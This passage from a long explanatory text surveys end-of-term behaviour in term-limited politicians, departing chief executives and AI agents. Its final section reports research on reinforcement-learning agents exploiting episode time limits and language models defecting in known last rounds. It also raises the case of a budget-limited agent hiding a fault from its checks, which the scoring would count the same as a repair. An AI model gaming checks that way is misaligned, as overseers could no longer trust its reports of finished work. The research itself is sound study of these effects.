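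Smart and Sturm (2013), in *Term limits and electoral accountability*, built a model in which such pressure does enough harm that a term limit helps. In each term a politician either leaves things alone or carries out a reform. The politician knows which is right, but voters never find out. They know only that leaving things alone is usually right. Some politicians are public-spirited and want whatever is right, while others are biased and want the reform more often than they should.

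Suppose leaving things alone is the right policy 70% of the time, but biased politicians want to do so only 30% of the time. Without a term limit, voters throw out anyone who reforms, because they suspect bias. If politicians care enough about future terms, even the public-spirited ones never reform. Voters then get the right policy 70% of the time and learn nothing about whom they have elected. Smart and Sturm prove that when politicians are patient enough, voters can do no better without a term limit.

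Suppose the law allows only two terms. A first-term politician who reforms gives up at most one future term, which in this model is never worth more than getting one's way today. Everyone therefore follows their own judgement from the start. Public-spirited politicians are always right, while biased ones are right 60% of the time because they still carry out every needed reform. If half of newcomers are public-spirited, first-term policy is right 80% of the time.

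Voters also learn from what politicians do in their first term. They re-elect those who left things alone, who are 70% of the public-spirited politicians and 30% of the biased ones. Second-term politicians are therefore 70% public-spirited, and they choose the right policy 88% of the time. Averaged over all terms, voters get the right policy about 83% of the time, compared with 70% without a term limit. Smart and Sturm call the change in politicians' conduct the "truthfulness effect" and the improvement in who gets re-elected the "selection effect".

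The result depends heavily on how many politicians are public-spirited, what voters can see, and whether politicians enjoy office for its own sake. If only one newcomer in ten were public-spirited, honest behaviour would give voters the right policy about 65% of the time, and voters would be better off with the timid politicians. If voters could always see which policy was right, they could re-elect whoever chose it, and a term limit would only do harm. If politicians enjoy office for its own sake, they may also play safe in the first of two terms. A one-term limit could then be best, because only politicians in their last term act on what they know.

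In this model, voters should on average be happier with a second-term lame duck than with a newcomer, or they would never re-elect anyone. Ferraz and Finan's finding of corruption among second-term mayors seems to contradict this. Smart and Sturm suggest that those mayors had other merits. A mayor who is good at attracting firms to the town may also collect more bribes from them. The finding that second-term mayors provided more public goods fits this explanation rather well, although voters may also be less rational than the model assumes.

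Estimates of these effects by Aruoba and colleagues are less favorable to strict limits. They fitted a model of elections to governors' approval ratings and used it to predict the effects of other rules. They estimate that 52% of governors work hard whether or not they can run again. Of the rest, 27% work hard in the first term if a second is possible. In the model, allowing two terms instead of one makes voters 4.2% better off, and about two-thirds of this gain comes from governors working harder to keep the job.

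The remaining third comes from better selection. The problem that Smart and Sturm described reduces this benefit by an estimated 30%, because governors who work hard only to win re-election are hard to tell apart from those who would work hard anyway. In the model, voters would choose better if no governor worked hard just to win re-election, but they would be worse off overall because they would lose the extra work.

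That conclusion follows partly from the model's assumptions that hard work is always good for voters and that approval ratings measure how good it is. A governor who chose a popular policy knowing it was wrong would count as performing well. The 4.2% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what voters gain from governors' effort, but it doesn't show whether they lose something to governors' timidity.

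The figure also compares two terms with one, so it supports letting governors run again at least once but is not evidence for stopping them at two. In a 2015 draft, Aruoba and colleagues calculated that a third term would add a further 2.8%. They also describe a study by Sieg and Yoon (2017), in which governors differ in ability and ideology instead of effort. In that study, a two-term limit generally leaves voters up to 6% worse off than no limit, unless voters tire enough of long-serving politicians.

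Term limits may have benefits unrelated to how the outgoing politician behaves. *Can term limits reduce political sabotage?* (2025) examined nearly 7 million television advertisements from elections for governor between 2000 and 2020, and found that campaigns were much less negative when the sitting governor couldn't run. Smart and Sturm note that limits could also discourage public-spirited politicians from running at all, because limits reduce the value of office proportionately more for them than for biased politicians. However, they cite a study of state legislatures that found little change in the kind of people elected.

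The argument that term limits improve how outgoing politicians govern assumes that these politicians have sound judgement, which the fear of losing office was suppressing. Fowler doubts that this is usually true. Governors who no longer have to please voters may turn to neglected long-term problems, but they may equally do less work or choose policies they personally prefer.

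## Chief executives close to departure

The horizon problem is the claim that departing chief executives cut spending that pays off after they leave. Research and development (R&D) is the natural place to look for it, because most R&D spending takes years to pay off and companies publish how much they spend on it each year. This gives researchers an advantage over those who study departing governors.

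American accounting rules also make R&D tempting to cut. As Du and Lin (2011) explain in *CEO Turnover, Equity-Based Compensation And Firm's Investment Decisions*, companies must deduct the whole cost of R&D and advertising from profit in the year they spend it, but they spread the cost of a machine or building over its working life. A chief executive who cancels $10 million of research therefore raises this year's profit by $10 million, while cancelling a $10 million machine that would have lasted ten years raises it by only about $1 million. If the executive's bonus is 5% of profit, the first decision adds $500,000 to it and the second $50,000. Du and Lin cite an estimate that the benefits of R&D last five to ten years, so much of the loss from cancelled research would come after the executive had left.

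### Three early studies and three answers

In *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, Dechow and Sloan (1991) studied companies in industries with heavy ongoing research and found that chief executives spent less on R&D during their final years in office. The reduction was smaller when the executive owned stock in the company.

Dechow and Sloan found no matching reduction in investments whose cost companies spread over several years, such as factories. Cutting only R&D looks more like an attempt to raise reported profit than indifference to the future, which would have given executives reason to neglect both. Dechow and Sloan also found no sign that the lower R&D spending went with poor company performance.

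A year later, Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected to find the same effect, but found that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be largest in a chief executive's final years. They had good reasons for their expectation. The typical executive was close to leaving, compared with the time many investments take to pay off. Bonuses based on accounting profit were also an important part of executives' pay, and executives responded to them in predictable ways.

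Gibbons and Murphy called this surprising and offered several possible explanations. One explanation, which later work suggests, is that executives tend to invest more the longer they have been in charge. If spending rises throughout an executive's tenure, it can be highest in the last years even if the executive holds back a little at the end.

Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*, considered the possibility that a company in trouble might both cut its research budget and replace its chief executive. R&D would then fall before the departure, but not because of the executive's short horizon.

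Murphy and Zimmerman used *Forbes* magazine's annual pay surveys from 1971 to 1989. According to Du and Lin's account of the study, departing executives did not reduce R&D in their last two years. Their successors reduced it in each of their first four years, even though new chief executives should have the longest horizons. After allowing for company performance and its effect on who leaves, Murphy and Zimmerman found no significant link between a chief executive's departure and spending on R&D, advertising or capital projects.

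Murphy and Zimmerman also separated companies that were doing well from those doing badly. R&D and advertising spending fell around departures at the poor performers and hardly changed at the good ones. If the horizon problem were the cause, executives who retire on schedule should have made the largest cuts, because they have known the date for years. Murphy and Zimmerman attributed the declines to poor performance, which is hard to reconcile with Dechow and Sloan's finding that performance played no part.

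### How two comparisons can disagree

Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, reviewed earlier studies and found that their results tended to depend on their design. Most of the evidence for R&D cuts came from comparisons across companies, which showed lower R&D spending where the chief executive was older or had served longer. Cazier then followed the same executives from year to year at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, and found no evidence that they cut R&D as retirement approached.

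An invented example shows how both results can come from the same companies. In an industry of 200 drug companies, 100 develop new drugs and spend 12% of sales on R&D, and 100 copy old drugs and spend 2%. Every chief executive retires at 65. The developers appoint theirs at age 45 and the copiers at 60, and no executive ever changes the budget.

In a typical year, 10 of the developers and 40 of the copiers have a chief executive in the last two years before retirement. On average, these 50 companies spend 4% of sales on R&D and the other 150 spend 8%. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that executives halve their research budgets as they approach retirement, even though each executive spends the same share of sales on R&D from appointment to retirement.

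Real companies differ in a similar way. Lammertink's master's thesis, *The CEO career horizon problem* (2022), cites Cazier's finding that companies that do more research tend to appoint chief executives with longer careers ahead of them. Lammertink also studied 290 S&P 500 companies between 2010 and 2020, using three designs. Comparing companies within the same industry gave some support to the usual claims about retirement, at least those about how executives' shares and options affect their decisions. That support disappeared when Lammertink compared each company only with itself. In the third design, which followed each executive within a company, R&D rose as retirement approached, the opposite of the usual result.

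Following the same executive over time also has a weakness. Each year brings the executive closer to retirement, so anything else that changes steadily over the period can look like an effect of approaching retirement. If research budgets were rising across the economy for unrelated reasons, they would also rise as each executive neared retirement. This might explain Lammertink's reversed result, and it could also hide a small cut in research spending. Cazier's finding is a strong reason to distrust the comparisons across companies, but it doesn't rule out that some retiring executives cut the research budget.

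### Contracts that run out

Chief executives approach retirement gradually, as they grow older and serve longer. Some researchers have therefore looked for horizons that change faster or follow a timetable set in advance.

Many American chief executives have contracts for a fixed number of years. A company that dismisses one early has to pay severance or risk a lawsuit, so an executive in the first year of a five-year contract is safer than one in the last. *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies*, an article in strategy+business, describes Moqi Xu's study of 3,717 employment contracts and summaries of terms from 2,371 American companies, covering 1989 to 2008. Investment fell by 8% in the second-to-last year of a contract and by another 9% in the last. Executives on five-year contracts spent 20% more on capital projects in the first year than in the last. Xu found no improvement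 in profit as contracts neared their end, so if executives were cutting investment to improve their results, it doesn't seem to have worked.

Companies with good opportunities may both invest more and offer longer contracts, so a link between the two may not be causal. *The costs and benefits of long-term CEO contracts*, which also uses 3,717 contracts, addresses this by using legal differences between American states that should affect how well a contract protects an executive without affecting the company's investment opportunities. Executives with more time left on their contracts still invested more. *CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation* uses regulations that limit contract length, and estimates that an extra year leads to better-quality innovation, partly because executives put more money into exploratory research.

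An executive whose contract is ending may keep the job, because the company can renew the contract. *CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts* (2019), a study of 3,954 fixed-term contracts, reports that executives were more likely to leave when their contracts were close to expiring, and that their departure then depended more on performance. An executive in the last year of a contract may therefore have more to lose from a bad result than at any other time. In this respect the executive is more like a governor facing re-election than a lame duck. The position also resembles that of the Argentine legislators who drew short terms in the lottery and did less long-term work, even though they could run again.

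Executives whom a company can dismiss at any time have no contractual end date to anticipate, but Xu found that they invested much less than executives on fixed terms throughout their time in office. Job insecurity seems to discourage investment with or without a contractual end date.

Misreporting does not necessarily get worse towards the end either. *CEO Employment Contract Horizon and Financial Reporting Discretion* reports that executives overstated profits more aggressively early in their first contract than late in it. Holmström's model of career concerns predicts that effort is also higher early on, because early results affect a reputation most.

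### Pay that executives can collect sooner

An executive's pay may include stock options, which let the executive buy the company's shares at a fixed price and so profit if the share price rises above it. The executive usually has to wait several years before using an option, and loses it by leaving before the end of this vesting period.

In 2004, the new American accounting rule FAS 123-R required companies to deduct the cost of options from reported profits, including options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. A company could avoid the charge for old options by letting them vest immediately, and Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that did. Immediate vesting reduced chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options by 78%. The executives could now sell much sooner, for a reason that had little to do with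 their companies' investment prospects.

Companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to comply with the rule first and were much more likely to speed up vesting in 2005, while the others were more likely to do so in 2006. The two groups were otherwise very similar. A general downturn would have hit both in the same year, so Ladika and Sautner could check whether each group cut investment in the year it tended to speed up vesting.

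Researchers found that early vesting of stock options led executives to cut R&D and capital spending by a total of $14 million at the median company. The cuts were larger where the executive's incentive horizon had shortened more. Shortly afterwards, these companies reported higher profits and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose temporarily. Over the next year, the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

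Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013) reached a similar result in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* without relying on a rule change. They measured how much of each executive's equity was due to vest in the coming year under grants made several years earlier, and found that investment grew more slowly when that amount was larger.

These two studies are probably the best evidence that a shorter horizon makes executives invest less. But most of the executives stayed in their jobs after the wait for their money ended. Sautner (2016), in *Do top executives behave myopically?*, reported from an earlier draft that voluntary departures rose from 6.9% to 11% after early vesting. A few executives may therefore have planned to sell their shares and leave before the costs of the investment cuts appeared.

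The time an executive has left in the job can also differ from the time they must hold their shares. An executive who retires next month but can't sell any shares for five years still has a stake in how the company does after they leave, while one who plans to stay for a decade but can sell everything tomorrow has less reason to wait for research to pay off.

### Executives who fall ill

Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019), in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, looked for events that shorten an executive's time in office without anyone at the company choosing it. They searched public reports about American chief executives between 1992 and 2015 for their own serious illness, or the serious illness or death of a spouse, child, parent or sibling. Their final sample was 60 cases in which the executive stayed in the job long enough to compare the years before and after.

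The events shortened careers. Affected executives were more likely to leave and had less time left in office than others, even after allowing for retirement age. The table shows how their companies changed compared with similar companies whose executives had no such event.

| Measure, as a share of the company's assets | Level before the event | Change relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|
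| R&D | 6.52% | Down 0.75 percentage points |
| Capital spending | 3.10% | Down 1.84 percentage points |

The companies also paid more to shareholders, and their profitability and share performance improved. Aktas and colleagues found no increase in earnings manipulation or in the executives' pay. They conclude that the executives were probably dropping projects of little value rather than good ones. As an example of harmless cuts, they cite a study by Brav and colleagues, which found that companies targeted by activist hedge funds spent less on R&D but improved their innovation output.

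This design holds the person constant, and in most cases the executive knew about the illness before the company or investors did. Unlike a retirement date, the shock was also unrelated to how the company chose its chief executive. The design's main weakness is that serious illness and grief do more than shorten a career. An executive undergoing cancer treatment may start fewer projects because of exhaustion, and may also care about different things. Aktas and colleagues mention evidence that health problems and other personal distractions make company directors less committed to their boards.

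The improvement in performance came mainly from companies whose executives had expected to stay longest, and so had the most years to lose, which is some evidence that the shorter horizon mattered. However, both groups cut investment, and each group was small, with 60 cases in all.

### Spending on themselves

A departing executive may spend Friday afternoons playing golf or charge a holiday to the company, and R&D budgets wouldn't show it. *The CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China* (Fang, He and Conyon, 2018) looks for such behaviour at 1,278 listed Chinese companies whose chief executive left between 2003 and 2011.

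They first predicted each company's administrative spending from its size, industry, growth and other characteristics. They left out staff pay and other items that an executive can't easily adjust, and counted items such as travel, cars, training and consultants' fees. They called any spending above the prediction managerial slack.

Slack was about 4% higher in an executive's last two years than in the previous two years at the same company, or about 3% higher when executives who were forced out are excluded. At an average company, the increase was between 2.3 and 3.1 million yuan, several times the average executive's pay of about 0.5 million. Executives' pay also rose in the final years, so the extra spending was probably not compensation for low salaries.

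The increase depended heavily on who was watching. It was 4% at state-owned companies, while private companies had no significant increase. It was 15% where independent directors made up no more than a third of the board, compared with 2% where they made up more. (Only about one in six of the yearly records came from companies with the less independent boards.)

Slack is a rough measure, since an unusually large travel bill may come from a holiday or from visits to new customers. Executives may also gain power over their boards the longer they serve, which would raise spending in later years even without an approaching exit. Still, the result fits the condition that an agent needs discretion the principal can't easily observe. Chinese companies did not have to itemise this spending, whereas a large fall in research spending is visible in a company's accounts.

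### Does owning shares help?

Dechow and Sloan's result on stock ownership suggests that a simple remedy for the horizon problem is to have executives own more shares. As long as investors understand what research is worth, an executive with many shares will lose money by cutting it before leaving.

Later studies support the remedy less clearly. At the Chinese companies, Fang and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in slack only where the chief executive owned no shares. But when they tested directly whether ownership changed the size of the rise, they found no statistically significant effect. A study by Matta and Beamish, which Lammertink discusses, found that executives close to retirement made fewer international acquisitions if they had large holdings of shares and valuable options. They seem to have been protecting their wealth from a late mistake. The executives Ladika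 and Sautner studied also had plenty of equity, and they cut investment once they were free to sell it.

When executives can sell their shares probably matters as much as how many they own. But even well-designed delays may not remove the problem. In the model in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, the best possible contract defers managers' pay, yet they still manipulate their results more in their final years.

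Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, argue that R&D cuts before a chief executive retires can protect shareholders. They start from the fact that R&D spending is public, so a board that disliked the cuts could see them and object. If it doesn't object, it may have a reason.

In one model, a chief executive starts a research project, may privately learn how promising it is, and retires before it produces any revenue. An executive who is about to sell shares gains by announcing good news and withholding bad news. The company may then keep spending money on a drug that the executive knows will fail. A retiring executive, unlike one with many years left, would not suffer the consequences of that waste. The larger the project, the more the share price depends on news about it, and the stronger the temptation to hide a failure. Shareholders are therefore better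 off if a retiring executive starts a smaller project.

Giving the executive more shares doesn't solve this problem, because the shares make hiding bad news profitable. Ramanan and Gong show that R&D would fall before retirement even if the executive owned the whole company and sold it on leaving. They recommend tying a retiring executive's pay less to the share price and more to direct measures of research.

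Their example is the drug company Eli Lilly. Its R&D spending fell from 20.75% of revenue in 2005 to 18.76% in 2007. Late in 2007, the company published encouraging news about six drugs it planned to launch, and its chief executive, Sidney Taurel, retired shortly afterwards. Under the next chief executive, R&D rose to 21.13% of revenue. This sequence fits both the model and the ordinary horizon problem equally well. The argument shows that a fall in R&D before a retirement isn't proof of harm to shareholders, but not how often such cuts help them.

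### How much of the familiar claim survives

Boards may be one reason studies of retiring executives find so little on average. A compensation committee knows when its chief executive is likely to retire and can adjust the pay accordingly. Liu and Liu (2020), in *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee*, cite a study by Cheng, who found that as executives approached retirement, changes in their yearly option grants moved with changes in R&D spending, so executives who cut research received smaller grants. The link was absent when neither retirement nor another short-term pressure was a concern. If boards routinely do this, researchers could find no cuts even though executives would make them if left alone.

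Liu and Liu's own data, 13,606 yearly records from S&P 1500 companies between 1998 and 2011, give this explanation some support. Retiring executives were more likely to cut R&D when they had more power over the company and when its directors had served longer. But Liu and Liu tested six characteristics of executives and boards, and one or two links can appear by chance in that many tests.

Another possibility is that different executives want different things from their last years. Cho and Kim's *Horizon problem and firm innovation* covers 681 American companies over ten years and reports fewer breakthrough innovations under chief executives close to retirement. Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu (2025), in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, studied the patents of 105 American oil and gas companies from 2003 to 2017. They found that radical innovation, which in this industry meant renewable energy,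 was more common under executives with either a long or a short time until retirement than under those in between. They suggest that executives near retirement become more interested in what they will leave behind, though their study did not measure motives. Oil companies also offer an unusually visible way to leave a legacy, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

Later work has also overstated the claim. Fang and colleagues cite Dechow and Sloan as evidence that departing executives cut advertising and capital spending, but Dechow and Sloan found no evidence that capital spending fell along with R&D.

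The horizon problem is now hard to defend as a general claim about people who are about to retire. Among the studies that follow executives or their companies over time, Murphy and Zimmerman found no cuts that they could attribute to the horizon, Cazier found none at all, and Lammertink found a rise. There is much better support for the narrower claim that executives invest less when they can soon sell their shares, or when their contracts are running out and their jobs depend on the next results. In both cases they still gain from looking good in the short run. An executive with a fixed retirement date, no bonus tied to this year's profit and no shares to sell would have little reason to cut research, however close the last day was.

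## Controlled experiments with AI agents that know when the end comes

Researchers can run an AI agent through almost the same final period a thousand times and reveal the end date in only half of the runs, which is impossible with a chief executive's last year in office. They can also set the agent's rewards themselves, so they know what it stands to gain at the end. Researchers studying executives had to infer this from contracts and share sales.

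### Agents trained up to a time limit

The simplest demonstrations predate language-model agents. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) studied agents whose training episodes stopped after a fixed number of steps. These agents were simple programs that moved around grids or controlled simulated cars and robots, and learned only from the points they scored. As in most such training, nothing after the cut-off counted towards the score.

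In the "Last Moment" task, the agent starts in a safe place. At each step, it can stay, which scores nothing, or jump, which scores 1 point. Jumping lands it in a trap with no exit, where it loses 1 point at every step until the episode ends. An agent that jumps with three steps left finishes with 1 − 2 = −1 point, and one that jumps with two steps left finishes with 0. The best plan is to stay until the final step and then jump, which earns 1 point because the episode ends before the trap takes any points away.

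The agent can follow this plan only if it is time-aware. Without a count of the steps left, it can't tell the final step from any other, so its best policy is never to jump. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, so the effect comes only from knowing when the end is.

The "Queue of Cars" task shows how the right amount of risk can change as time runs out. A car is stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from the exit, and scores 1 point if it gets there in time. At each step it can wait, which moves it up a slot half the time, or overtake. Overtaking moves it up 80% of the time, but there is a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. (In the remaining 10% of cases, the car stays where it is.)

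Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5, so the agent should overtake. With two steps left, it can wait first and overtake only if the queue doesn't move, which succeeds with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90.

If it overtakes at once, and tries again if it has neither advanced nor crashed, the probability is

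0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

Waiting is now slightly better, and with three steps left the gap widens, to 0.95 against 0.89. An agent that crashes loses only its chance of still reaching the exit, and that chance shrinks as time runs out. The time-aware agents learned to adjust how much risk they took to the time and distance left. Agents without a clock settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking, which differed between training runs.

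The best-known example is a simulated one-legged robot that scores by hopping forward. Pardo and colleagues trained it on episodes of 300 steps and included the time left in its input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain a little extra distance, a behavior they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Robots trained without the time left did not learn to do this.

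This is an example of taking gains now at a later cost, one of the behaviours that the departing sales representative might show. It required no dislike of work or wish to get away with anything, because training produced the behaviour that the scoring rule rewarded.

A clock can also help an agent avoid wasted effort. In another task, the agent had three steps to reach one of two goals on a grid and lost a point for every move. Without a clock, it learned to head for the nearest goal even when it couldn't get there in time, whereas with a clock it stayed put in those cases. Time-aware agents also did better on several standard robot-control tasks, so designers have good reasons to tell an agent how long it has left.

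### Counting what comes after the cut-off

A time limit in training is often only a convenience. Trainers may stop episodes early so that the agent meets many different starting situations, even though they want it to keep working indefinitely. For such cases, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of what the agent could have gone on to score. The value of an episode with *n* steps left then becomes

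points scored before the cut-off + *γ*ⁿ × estimated value of the situation at the cut-off.

The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so later points count a little less. The estimate comes from the agent's own predictions, which improve during training.

In the Last Moment task, this would remove the reason to jump. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trap's penalties add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points in the long run. A jump on the final step would be worth 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98 points, compared with 0 for staying. In the Queue of Cars, a car still waiting at the cut-off would keep most of the value of the point it could expect to score later, so it would have no reason to take a last-minute risk.

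Pardo and colleagues tested the method on the hopping robot. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Robots trained on short episodes without the added estimate did much worse. The successful robots had no clock, but adding one should do little harm under this scoring rule, because a robot can no longer gain by exploiting the cut-off.

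How well the remedy works depends on how accurate the estimate is. A hopping robot is in much the same situation at step 200 as at step 50, so it has plenty of experience from which to predict what comes next. An agent running an online shop would need to predict next month's refunds and lost customers from this month's decisions, which is much harder.

### Language agents trained on a budget

Developers now also train language models to work within limits. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models to complete tasks by writing code over many turns. Each task had a budget of tokens, turns or calls to other software. At every turn, the agent saw its total budget and how much remained.

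Before this training, the models struggled to finish tasks within budget even though they could already see the budget. Training that rewarded success and penalised overspending taught them to manage the budget much better than training that rewarded success alone. With a suitable penalty, they adjusted their spending to the stated budget and the difficulty of the task, even for budgets they had not seen in training.

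Lamb and colleagues compared eleven ways of scoring the agents. Three of the simplest show how much the details matter to an agent that is running out of budget:

| Outcome | Success only | Overspending scores 0 | Overspending scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds over budget | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fails over budget | 0 | 0 | −1 |

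Under the middle rule, an agent that can't finish in time loses nothing by carrying on past the limit. If overspending scores −1, the agent does better to stop, and this rule generally produced the best compliance with the budget. A penalty that grew with the amount of overspending most often produced the most successes within a given budget.

In all these schemes, the score depends only on how much the agent used and whether it passed the task's checks. Suppose an agent is nearly out of budget and can repair a fault properly or hide it from the checks. Both would score 1, and hiding the fault might use less of the budget. The two main measures that Lamb and colleagues report, success within budget and compliance with the budget, wouldn't distinguish an agent that hid the fault from one that repaired it. The training teaches agents to respond to an approaching limit, but whether they finish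 the work properly or hide its faults depends on what the checks cover.

### Telling a language model which round is last

An agent trained with a time limit has reached the end many times during training. In most experiments on language models in repeated games, the models get no such practice. Researchers take a model that is already trained, describe the game in words, and ask for a move.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026), Pal, Mallela and colleagues used the same payoffs as the game between the two sales representatives. They labelled the choices L and R and avoided words such as "cooperate". Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 each played the other four and a copy of itself, making 15 pairings.

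When the instructions said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When the instructions said exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played and never earlier. The other four models still cooperated throughout, so GPT-5 gained 2 extra points in each game against them.

None of the models showed signs of unravelling. Two copies of GPT-5 had good reason to expect defection in round 10, so by backward induction each should have defected in round 9, but neither did. The other four models didn't defect even in the last round, which takes much simpler reasoning because defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

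*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published in April 2026, covers 25 models and 7,668 ten-round sequences of play. The instructions included the number of rounds. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
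| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | Under 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation fell before the last round rather than in it, from 79% in round 5 to 56% in round 9. In round 10 it cooperated in 41 of its 72 games, compared with 40 in round 9, which gives the 57% in the final column. The larger models in this experiment played only against simple programs, some of which always defect or choose at random. Over the whole game, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after its partner had defected, so most of its last-round defections were probably retaliation.

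The change from round 9 to round 10 is a better measure of an end-of-term effect. Gemini 3 Pro went from cooperating in 33 of 61 games to none, and GPT-4.1 from 32 of 68 games to one. GPT-5 Nano was already cooperating in almost no games, so unlike Gemini 3 Pro, it did not change its behaviour because the end had come, even though their last-round cooperation rates were similar (0.5% and zero).

Behavior also varied among models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 53 of 87 games in round 9 and 28 in round 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated equally often in both rounds. The larger models played each game only once against each program, so chance may explain small differences between them, but it does not explain a fall from 33 games to none.

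The figures also combine ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the others include contributing to a common fund and deciding whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Selfish play is better defined in some of these games than in others, so the rates are not directly comparable with the human ones. Still, cooperation by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 fell further in one round than it does in most groups of people, and several Claude models cooperated in the last round more often than practised human players usually do.

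Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 66% in round 5 to 54% in round 8, but no further in round 9, so its last-round collapse did not start early. This is weaker evidence against unravelling than the games between copies of GPT-5, because a program playing tit-for-tat never defects first, so its opponent has no reason to try to defect before it does.

### An ending that begins a round early

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model can only cooperate or defect. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used a game that also allows partial defection. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro each decided how much of a product to sell, and the price was 15 minus the total quantity. If each agent considers only its own profit in the current round, both sell 5 units and each earns 25. If both hold back and sell 3.75 units, each earns about 28.

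In the run that Yao and colleagues describe, both agents started with a quantity of 5 and had cut it to 3.75 by round 5. In round 9, one of them raised its quantity to 4.5. In the final round, an agent chose 5.25, the most profitable reply to a partner selling 4.5. The end-of-term effect in this run therefore began one round before the last, with a small increase.

Yao and colleagues describe the agents' concern for each other as a weight that is 1 when an agent values the other's profit as much as its own and 0 when it ignores the other's profit. They propose a formula in which this weight shrinks steadily as the rounds run out. Their own example doesn't fit the formula very well, because the weight rose to 1 by round 5, was still 0.6 in round 9, and fell to 0 only in the last round. That looks more like a late collapse than a steady decline, but it is one illustrative run, so neither description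 deserves much confidence.

### Checking that the players knew

Cooperation in the last round is informative only if the player knew it was the last round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found a mistake about this in the first version of their paper. Their language models had played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and kept cooperating in roughly 89% to 95% of valid answers through to round 15. The first version compared this with the prediction of backward induction and wrongly said that the players knew an upper limit on the number of rounds.

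Pechon-Elkins and Chun went back to the original transcripts and instructions and found that the game always lasted 15 rounds, but the models were never told this. They saw the number of the current round and nothing about when the game would end, so cooperating in round 15 could be sensible. The corrected paper no longer treats the result as a departure from backward induction.

The audit also found a fault in how the experiment recorded answers. The experiment limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, and some models used them all on reasoning before giving a move. The software then filled in a fixed move without reporting a problem. These filled-in moves invalidated the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, and made up more than a third of the recorded moves in another of the games. If the fixed move was "cooperate", a model that ran out of tokens would look consistently cooperative.

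### Endings that come by chance

Other experiments tell the models how likely the game is to end after each round. The model then can't know which round is the last, so it has to judge whether the game is likely to last long enough to make cooperation worthwhile. With the usual payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation only if the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round.

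Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments on both sides of that threshold. They told the models to maximise their total score and gave them the probability that a match would end after each round. The models played each other and well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated.

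| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed where it should in theory, while GPT-4o mini's rose slightly, which put it at a disadvantage. After each phase of a tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros gave the higher-scoring players more copies and the lower-scoring ones fewer. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third phase, and Gemini ended up with 16 of the 24 places.

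The rise to 96% may reflect shorter matches rather than greater trust. Matches in that tournament averaged about 1.3 rounds. A player that opens by cooperating and later retaliates against defectors will look more cooperative in short matches because it rarely gets the chance to retaliate. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, and both models are now old.

Pal and colleagues ran a similar test with stopping probabilities from 1% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 played the same way at every probability. As the probability rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro became less willing to cooperate at the start and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less forgiving after defections. The 75% tournament is a harder test, because at 50% the game is right at the threshold and a model that carries on as before isn't clearly making a mistake.

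Some models respond to the kind of ending a game has but not to the ending itself. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a ten-round game for four players. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common fund. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off but increased the group's total.

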